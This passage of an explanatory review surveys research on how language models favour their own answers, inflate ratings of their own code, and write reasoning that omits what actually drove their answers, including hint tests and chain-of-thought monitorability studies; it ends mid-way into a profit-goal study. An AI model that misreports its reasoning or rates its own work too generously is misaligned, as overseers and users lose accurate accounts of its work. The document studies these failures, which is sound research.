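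Kumaran and colleagues tested three simple explanations. One was that Gemma copied whatever answer it saw. To test this, they gave it an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched away from the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but from its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. So it wasn't just copying, although it kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

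The model might also give text in the conversation more weight than its stored knowledge. To test whether this explained the bias, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the conversation. The bias remained, with switching rates of 17.2% when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the most informative control, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The result resembles Henkel and Mather's finding that people's memories favour the option they believe they chose. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring on any earlier answer.

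That is probably the best evidence that ownership matters. However, an answer from a model of similar size should have some influence, and in this control it had no measurable effect, while advice from another model had a large effect in the main experiment. This may be because the advice came with a stated accuracy. Repeating the control with the other model's accuracy stated would be a useful test.

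### Too much weight on criticism

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's reaction to advice with the ideal reaction from probability theory. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $q$ disagrees, its new confidence should be

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}.$$

If a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63, and it should keep the answer. But when the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence changed in response to disagreement by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. A drop that large would take its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the ideal amount.

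Advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the formula gives it no influence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched answers more than half the time when such advice disagreed with it, unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

Gemma was therefore overconfident in its answers when it could see them, and was swayed too much by criticism. When it saw its answer and received disagreeing advice, these errors partly cancelled out, leaving its confidence 0.09 too high on average, compared with 0.30 too low when it couldn't see the answer.

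Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models too deferential, which is the usual explanation of sycophancy. But they say sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because advice that agreed with the model had little excess influence, and the model was less likely to change its answer when it could see it. They didn't test a model without preference training. If Marta returned with Owen's side of the story, both deference and attachment to the earlier answer could affect the model's reply, but the study used questions about latitude, and its results may not apply to a quarrel.

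### Better memories of the chosen option

Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for how people rate or remember the options, which isn't quite the same as sticking with an answer. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this bias by comparing how often models attributed features to the option they had chosen and to the one they had rejected. For positive features, the difference in favour of the chosen option was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3 and 0.06 for DeepSeek R1. For negative features, GPT-4o showed no difference.

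The bias is clearly large only in GPT-4o mini. The differences for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 are smaller than their standard errors and could easily be noise. However, a separate variance test in the paper points to some effect of choice in all four models.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data in which favourable reasons usually accompany the chosen option. That sounds right, since people who explain a purchase mostly list its good points, but the researchers didn't examine any training data. Fine-tuning on 2,500 balanced examples nearly eliminated the bias in GPT-4o. Half of their method uses examples that evaluate the same feature as part of a chosen option and as part of a rejected one, to break the link between choice and praise. Used alone, these examples slightly increased the bias, which doesn't fit the proposed explanation well.

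### Rating one's own work

Programmers now often ask a model to review code that it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models rated their own work fairly. In one test, the models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The researchers asked for ratings in the same conversation, where the fix appeared as the model's own earlier output, and in a new conversation, where they pasted the same fix into the user's message.

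Models tended to rate a fix higher when it appeared as their own output, and the increase was larger for incorrect fixes than for correct ones. As a result, their ratings were worse at separating working fixes from faulty ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ratings scored 0.99 in new conversations, 0.92 when the model rated a fix from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The same model could identify the faulty fixes in a new conversation, so the lower scores don't come from a lack of ability.

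The bias also affected other kinds of judgment. Models rated identical essays about ethical dilemmas as less harmful when the essays appeared to be their own. In multiple-choice tests, they raised their rating of an option after selecting it. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but not all showed it in every setting. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

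Ratings depended heavily on whether the rater had actually written the code. When another model had written it, presenting it as the rater's own earlier output often had little or no effect. Stating the author outright also had very little effect. In new conversations, ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the code to the rater, another model or no one in particular.

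A label may be able to remove the bias even if it can't create it, which would reconcile this result with that of Kumaran and colleagues. They removed the bias just by labeling an answer as another model's, when the model would otherwise have treated it as its own. Khullar and colleagues added their labels to code in the user's message, where there was little bias to begin with.

Ordinary human dialogue could teach a model some of this even without containing any self-justification. Someone who posts code usually thinks it works, and is unlikely to rate it two out of ten in the next message. A model that predicts such conversations well would learn that speakers tend to stand by what they have just said. Training on assistant conversations could teach the same thing, and neither study tested base models. Human dialogue also doesn't explain why it matters whether the model really wrote the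 code, because a conversation containing another model's code can look exactly the same. Khullar and colleagues think that models somehow recognise their own output.

### Whichever name the prompt supplies

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), two of whom also worked on the Putin study, tested whether models favour themselves by name. They gave models lists of positive and negative words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. In the ChatGPT web interface, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT for 90% of words when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to the 50% expected with no preference.

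The likely reason is that hidden instructions in the web interface identify the model as ChatGPT, whereas the API version often can't identify which model it is. Adding one line identifying it as ChatGPT restored the preference. When the line instead identified it as a rival model, GPT-4o favoured that rival in more than 99% of its answers. Models even preferred a made-up model called Kingo when the prompt gave them that identity.

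So the preference depends on a name in the conversation and a learned association between "me" and "good". That association could come from people writing favourably about themselves, or from later training that gives an assistant a confident, likeable character. These experiments don't show which. A useful follow-up would be to repeat the first experiment in the Putin study, which used the ChatGPT web interface, through the API, giving the model no identity and then a false one. This would show whether the larger shift when the model is given a choice depends on it having a name for itself.

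### Credit and blame

People also justify themselves through self-serving bias, taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. An early survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found signs of this in models. It tested 20 models for 30 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.59 for self-serving bias, but only 0.12 for escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing project because one started it. The scenarios asked each model to imagine being a manager, so GPT-4o may have been predicting how managers behave and may have no tendency to excuse its own mistakes.

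*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) examines a related habit. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. For example, when Owen sends a bill out late, he thinks it's because Marta's half was late, while Marta thinks it's because he is unreliable.

GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failed tasks in which the fault was deliberately unclear. Half involved a user and an AI agent, and half involved one agent that planned a task and another that carried it out. Each tested model judged every account twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time had to blame either the agent or something external. Each row of the table covers 100 accounts.

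| Model and setting | Excused the agent only when playing it | Excused the agent only as reviewer | Blamed the agent in both roles | Blamed external causes in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, user and agent | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5, user and agent | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, two agents | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5, two agents | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two agents | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |

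If the models were merely inconsistent, the first two columns would be about equal. GPT-5's gap of 22 to 1 is clearly a bias, but GPT-5.1's 5 to 1 could be chance. Across the models tested, the human-like pattern appeared in 5% to 31% of accounts.

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent rather than the user in 94 of 100 accounts whichever role it had, which is almost the opposite of self-justification. Training an assistant to apologise and defer to users could produce this. But GPT-5.1 also wrote the accounts and may have made the agents look guiltier than it was supposed to. Other models blamed the agent in most of these accounts too.

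Li and colleagues state that models inherit such biases from human text, but they didn't test that. None of the models had done the failed work, so the results show how a model plays someone who has failed. In a later experiment, the researchers used financial questions for which they knew the true cause of each failure, and the model QwQ-32B still showed the human-like pattern in 14.7% of cases. However, that experiment asked models to play a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer, so some of the defensiveness came from following instructions.

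Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied agents that shared responsibility for real outcomes, at least within a game. The agents, all versions of Llama-3.3-70B, looked for food at nine locations. The riskier locations held more food but made an attack by a predator more likely. After practising alone, the agents played in pairs, and each pair went to the midpoint of its members' choices. Each agent then said how much of the credit for a success or the blame for an attack was its own, on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had already run the same game with 764 people. They measured self-serving bias as

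$$B = \text{average credit claimed} - \text{average blame accepted}.$$

The bias was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for the 800 agents. The agents chose the midpoint, an even split between themselves and their partner, in 74% of their ratings, so their small bias comes from the remaining quarter or so. They never took full responsibility, and they used about two of the five levels on average, compared with about four for people.

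Among people, the remaining bias came mainly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 47% of the credit for successes but accepted only 30% of the blame for attacks. Accepting less than half of the blame is reasonable, because caution makes an attack less likely. Among the agents, the bias came from the bolder partner, which claimed 66% of the credit but accepted 57% of the blame, while the cautious one took 43% of both. The bolder partner's lower share of the blame looks more like an excuse, because its choice had raised the risk. But the researchers had prompted the agents to have different attitudes to risk, and an agent told to be bold may also have been playing the kind of person who makes light of danger.

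## Are the reasons a model writes down the ones that produced its answer?

A model that stands by an earlier answer can usually give reasons for it, but those reasons may have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers test this by changing something in the prompt that affects the answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Asking the model isn't enough, because its reply is another explanation that may be inaccurate in the same way.

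Suppose researchers ask a model how much Marta owes if she and Owen equally split a £120 electricity bill plus a 5% late fee. The options are (A) £60, (B) £63, (C) £66 and (D) £126. The model adds £6 to £120, halves the result and picks B. In a new conversation, the researchers ask the same question but add that an expert thinks the answer is C. Now the model writes that Marta owes her £60 plus the £6 fee, which makes £66, and picks C. This reasoning looks plausible, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the expert's opinion, which changed the model's answer. "I wasn't sure, so I went with the expert" would have been a faithful explanation, although the answer would still be wrong.

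If the model had stuck with B, there would have been no influence to mention. If it had picked C even without the hint, leaving out the expert would prove nothing. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, separate these cases by comparing each answer with the one the model gives when it sees no hint. The faithfulness rate then covers only the answers that switched:

$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

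Models' answers also vary randomly from run to run, so some studies subtract the rate at which a model picks the hinted option when given no hint.

### From planted hints to ordinary questions

In the best-known early test, in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave a subtler hint by reordering the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which reduced their accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026).

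In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning rather than the question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning.

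If reasoning doesn't affect a model's answer, the model probably settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, but Lanham and colleagues point out that the reasoning could still be faithful. A model that immediately classifies a whale as a mammal can still state the fact it relied on. The same study also found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) attributes this partly to the measure, which rates a model as less faithful the more often it gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A weak model may do so because it nearly always picks option A, and a large model because it already has the information the reasoning would supply.

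In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. But *Lie to Me* (2026), which used different questions, hints and scoring, reports 74.8% for DeepSeek R1. A gap that large means neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

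The results also depend on whether researchers look for mentions of the hint in the reasoning trace or in the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but none of its final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99% of traces and 80% of answers. These are rough keyword counts, but a user who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's answer would apparently never learn about the hint.

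People rarely plant hints in real questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked ordinary yes-or-no questions in two opposite forms. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the two hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, arguing that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

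Arcuschin and colleagues compared 4,834 such pairs, on topics including places and film release dates, and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The rate was 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

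Arcuschin and colleagues say they haven't fully established the cause. Rewording a question might make a model recall different facts, which might then change its answer. That explanation fits less well when a model gives the same film two release dates, each supporting the answer it already tended to give. This is post-hoc rationalisation but not self-justification, because a tendency to answer "no" doesn't flatter anyone.

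### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Researchers can also check whether an answer came before its reasons by examining a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes for each token. Barez and colleagues describe a case that Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced in 2025. The model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8, but internally the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

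Tracing a single case takes a lot of work. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a simpler method on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded each model's activity at the last token before its reasoning began and averaged it separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

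$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

This "probe" predicts a yes if the activity on a new question points along $w$. The table shows the range of its scores across the five models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and how much written reasoning changed the models' accuracy.

| Task | Score for predicting the answer before any reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning (percentage points) |
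|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

Answers were hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models worked them out while reasoning. The pattern is less consistent between models, since Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, yet its logic answers were also the easiest to predict.

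A model's answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models solve maths problems, then restarted the reasoning 50 times from each step to see how often it reached the same answer. With thinking mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to get the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the restarted runs still wrote out their reasoning, so the model may not have had the answer at the start, just as someone good at long division is almost certain to get the right result without knowing it beforehand.

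Their results for wrong answers support the same conclusion. Only 1% to 3% of wrong answers were likely from the start with thinking off, and 12.4% with it on. Most would have been if models usually chose an answer first and then invented reasons for it. Individual steps could also have a large effect. In one geometry solution, a step where the model questioned a point's coordinates raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier, similarly worded check made no difference.

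Cox and colleagues also "steered" the models by adding a multiple of $w$ to their activity as they wrote. This flipped the answer often, and more often than an equally large random change did. In one example, a model correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

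The invented fact about Messi shows that a model can produce supporting reasons for an answer that something else has pushed it towards. It doesn't show how often this happens without steering. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the flips may have come from steering the answer directly. Steering rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

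Mirtaheri and Belkin combined probes with hint tests, using Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions in algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. They kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with scores of 0.65 to 0.82. The probe distinguished those switches from cases where the model would have picked the hinted answer anyway about as well as GPT-5 nano did from reading the full reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

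Mirtaheri and Belkin call the switches motivated reasoning, though the hint doesn't give the model a goal like those assigned in other experiments. The early probe might partly be detecting uncertainty, since a model that doesn't know an answer is more likely to follow a hint. For Qwen on one set of questions, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly at all in the middle, and with 95% accuracy near the end. This pattern is hard to explain by uncertainty alone, and suggests that the hint influenced the model again as it approached its answer.

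Their most effective hint was a previous turn in which the model appeared to have given the answer. That fits the evidence that models stick with answers that appear to be their own. But the prompt then asked the model to explain its reasoning, which encourages it to defend the answer more than to try the question again.

### When the task needs the steps

Written reasoning influences a model's answer most when the model can't reach that answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They changed one step in a correct solution (for example, a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the changed step hadn't determined the outcome. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

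| Model | School maths problems | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

These columns mix different kinds of error, because only the maths problems had altered numbers. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in hard arithmetic as well, 64.5% of the errors carried through to Gemma's answers, compared with 3.9% on the easy maths. So the same model's answers can depend on its written steps in one task and hardly at all in another.

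The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason, was much less likely to carry an error through. Jia and Mu think such training teaches models to check their work. If so, a low rate doesn't always mean the model ignored its written reasoning, since it may have read the faulty step and corrected it. The hard-reasoning figures may also be somewhat too high. Human annotators checked a sample of cases that an automatic rule had labelled as carried-through errors on those tasks, and found that 40% were mislabelled.

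This kind of test measures whether the text influences the answer, but not whether it describes everything that influenced the answer. In the bill example, the false sum may have led the model to £66, even though the model wrote that sum because of the expert's opinion.

Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that covers both. Their simple hint is an answer placed in the metadata around the question. Their complex hint requires a calculation, such as adding the positions of the letters X and D in the alphabet, counting from A as 0, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26, with a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. They argued that a model can follow the simple hint without mentioning it, but has to write out the calculation to follow the complex one. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

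Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint. The researchers measured unfaithfulness as

$$\Delta = \text{rate of following the hint without mentioning it} - \text{rate of picking that option with no hint}.$$

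With simple hints, $\Delta$ was positive for every model, from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5, where it was 0.05. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, though it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always showed the calculation.

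This is good evidence that it is harder for models to hide an influence when using it takes work. But Dhoot and colleagues note that they can't tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode the hint without writing out the steps, or because writing them out made the model less likely to use it.

When the researchers added four more kinds of puzzle, models often wrote out the solution even when they could have solved it silently, so need only partly explains their openness. Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as well without written reasoning as with it, while most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, fewer tasks may require written reasoning.

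### Where the habit could come from

Unfaithful reasoning resembles what the shoppers did when they picked stockings by position and then gave other reasons. A model could have learned it from people's after-the-fact explanations, from training examples in which another model wrote the reasoning to fit a known answer, or from rewards that depend only on the final answer. Researchers have partly tested the last two possibilities, but none of the studies described here varies the number of after-the-fact explanations in a model's pretraining data.

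Human text contains many explanations that don't show how the writer reached the answer, and many of these are honest. A textbook author knows the answer before writing the worked solution, and leaves out the false starts. A model trained on such text learns how a finished explanation reads, which may have little to do with how anyone found the answer.

Barez and colleagues describe an example of this from Lindsey and colleagues. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That description almost certainly came from human text, but people who say they carried the one usually did. The model applied an accurate human explanation to a different process, so it hadn't inherited a human habit of misreporting.

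Testing base models should help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful pairs at a rate of 3.25% in the base model Llama 3.1 70B and 2.09% in the assistant Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that models can rationalise without preference training, and that sycophancy is therefore not the only cause. However, the difference is small, and a bias towards yes or no could come from many features of text besides people's excuses.

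Base models are also hard to test. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple hint test on the base version of Olmo 3, and 78% of its hint-following answers didn't mention the hint. But the model often wrote no reasoning, gave the answer before the steps, or rambled for pages, so they draw no conclusion from that figure. Jia and Mu had a similar problem with a base version of Gemma, which rarely wrote reasoning in clear steps.

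The second possible source is easier to study. Developers often have questions with good answers but no written reasoning, so they show a model both and ask it to fill in the steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, point out that this trains a model on reasoning written by someone who knew the answer, although the model will later have to reason without it. One of their measures is how much seeing the answer $A$ reduces the writer's uncertainty about each token $r_t$ of the reasoning, given the question $Q$:

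$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If $G$ is large, the answer guides the reasoning throughout.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer backfired. It slightly reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning but raised the scaled value of $G$ from 47.5 to about 52.6. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear. Having the writer first outline the kinds of steps needed, without any specific results, lowered the value to 33.3.

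Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on a 2025 maths competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary backwards reasoning, and to 44.2 with the best version of the outline method. They conclude that reasoning driven by the answer teaches harmful habits. The comparison between methods supports this to some extent, but every version lowered the score, and the training data contained no maths of comparable difficulty. Peng and colleagues measured the trained models' performance, not the faithfulness of their explanations, so it remains unclear whether such training makes a model rationalise more.

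Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, come closer to testing this. They trained a small Olmo 3 model to write out reasoning for questions that included the answer. As training went on, its answers depended less and less on that reasoning. However, the test questions also included the answer, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to justify an answer it is given, but not that it would do the same when it had to find the answer itself.

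Liu and colleagues attribute post-hoc rationalisation to the third source. They argue that training rewards a correct final answer whether or not the answer depends on the written reasoning. They are right about the incentives, but this only means that the reward doesn't discourage rationalisation. They didn't test whether the reward produces any.

In the closest test, Dhoot and colleagues gave Olmo 3 simple hints after each stage of training. They used 100 questions that the model could usually answer at every stage, with 20 attempts at each. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hint in 19% of attempts, and 43% of those answers didn't mention it, after a correction for chance. Preference training raised that share to 57%. After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the share was 51%, not significantly different from the previous stage, and the model followed the hint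 in only 10% of attempts.

So rewarding final answers didn't noticeably increase concealment in Olmo 3. Arcuschin and colleagues' results are consistent with this: models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, had some of the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. But Olmo 3 is only one family, and it had already been through two other training stages, so these rewards might have a different effect on a model with a different starting point.

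The way the study scored concealment is also open to question. After the final stage, 76% of the answers the judge counted as concealing the hint still named something in the metadata. Some relied on a "success rate" listed next to the planted answer. That reasoning is odd, but it partly reveals where the influence came from.

The transcripts show a clearer change at the preference stage. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 often worked out the right answer, wrote that it conflicted with the metadata, and openly switched to the hinted answer, in one case adding "but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it more often searched for a derivation of the hinted answer and presented the result as its own. If Olmo 3 learned to rationalise at this stage, it learned from the difference between two Qwen models' replies, and no person had rated those replies.

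## Does a model bend its reasoning when it is given a motive?

A planted hint points a model towards an answer without giving it a motive to favour that answer. Owen, by contrast, has a reason to want the late fee to be all Marta's fault, because then he has nothing to apologise for. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion favoured in advance. The standard account of it in people is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990).

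Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion and use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the facts and methods most likely to lead to it. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their successes than their failures. But people with a directional goal still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't build one. They also keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity", because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had had a different goal.

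Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of the reasoning. An assistant has no obvious preference about who caused the late fee, so researchers testing the idea have to supply one. They can state a goal in the prompt, assign a persona with interests, or train the model with rewards that favour one outcome.

An objection to research on motivated reasoning in people also applies to models. In the 1970s, critics argued that people might reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit their existing beliefs, not because they wanted to reach them. For example, someone who usually passes exams can reasonably blame a failure on bad luck. A prompt can similarly shift a model's conclusion without motivating it, by changing what seems plausible or what the task appears to be.

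### Four political studies, ten models

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave models the materials from four studies of how Americans form political opinions. The original studies had 8,558 participants. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law. To create a directional goal, the original researchers told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. To create an accuracy goal, they told others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. The directional instruction moved people towards their party's position, while the accuracy instruction made no difference. The other studies covered politicised claims about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and party conflict over oil drilling, immigration, taxes and education.

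The plan called for 3,574 responses from each model, spread over 73 experimental conditions. Pate and colleagues then compared the models' results with people's using Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of conditions and checks whether people and the model agree on which one produced the higher result. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs on which they agree and $D$ the number on which they disagree. A value of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

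No model had a strong correlation with people in any of the four studies. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Only three of the 22 usable correlations were statistically significant, and five were negative.

Pate and colleagues dropped 18 of the 40 expected correlations, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku, because more than 10% of a model's answers were missing in at least one condition. The missing answers weren't random, and some came from the conditions that matter most. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer mainly after the directional instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so mainly when there was no such instruction.

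The paper calls its subjects "base" models only because the prompts didn't assign a persona. All ten had already been trained as assistants, so the result isn't evidence about models fresh from pretraining.

The failure is also less surprising given that, in people, much of the effect comes from party loyalty, and an assistant without a persona may have no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats where they could, because most models lean left, but a model can lean left without being loyal to a party. The prompts may never have given the models a motive as Kunda defines it.

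As a check, they reran the fracking and nanotube study on some of the models with personas that specified details such as party, ideology, age and income. The correlations with people were all below 0.24. This is some evidence that a persona isn't enough, but the study was a difficult one to use because models in the main run had supported both technologies in nearly every condition, which left little variation to compare with people's.

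### Personas and professional roles

Pate and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 study by Saloni Dash and colleagues. That study gave models personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender, and reported human-like motivated reasoning. If both results hold, the personas probably supplied the motive that the plain prompts lacked, although the failed rerun with personas makes this less certain.

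Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, assigned professional roles. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, writing as a judge, as a lawyer for one side, or with no role. For the criminal cases, they also wrote as a prosecutor. Other models then listed the facts in each ruling, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to the defence (or to the plaintiff in private law), and checked which ones the summary included. The slant of a summary is

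$$F = \text{share of favourable facts included} - \text{share of unfavourable facts included}.$$

Summaries written in the role of a lawyer for one side left out more facts than those written as a judge or with no role, but the slant in their omissions was tiny. With GPT-4o as the checker, it was 0.012 for defence lawyers and 0.001 for prosecutors. Summaries written with no role scored 0.047, so they favoured the defence more than the defence lawyers' summaries did. The results for private law were weaker still, and the two checking models often disagreed.

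Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much bigger difference when they read the summaries of ten cases. They judged that every summary o1 wrote as a defence lawyer favoured the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of those it wrote as a prosecutor. Only five of the ten cases were criminal, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the slant comes more from argument and emphasis than from the number of facts.

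The prompts explain much of this. Cho and colleagues told the defence lawyer to present the arguments for the client and rebut likely counterarguments, whereas the prosecutor had to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. A model with no preference would write a one-sided summary if asked to. Stillwell and Baumeister's participants, by contrast, slanted a story after identifying with one of its characters, though nobody had asked them to argue that character's case.

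### "Maximize profitability"

A company that deploys a model is more likely to give it a business goal than a persona. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight reasoning models play a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model reviewed a document with an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In one document, workplace injuries rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board. Some prompts added a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability". It also warned against raising routine matters and against missing serious risks.

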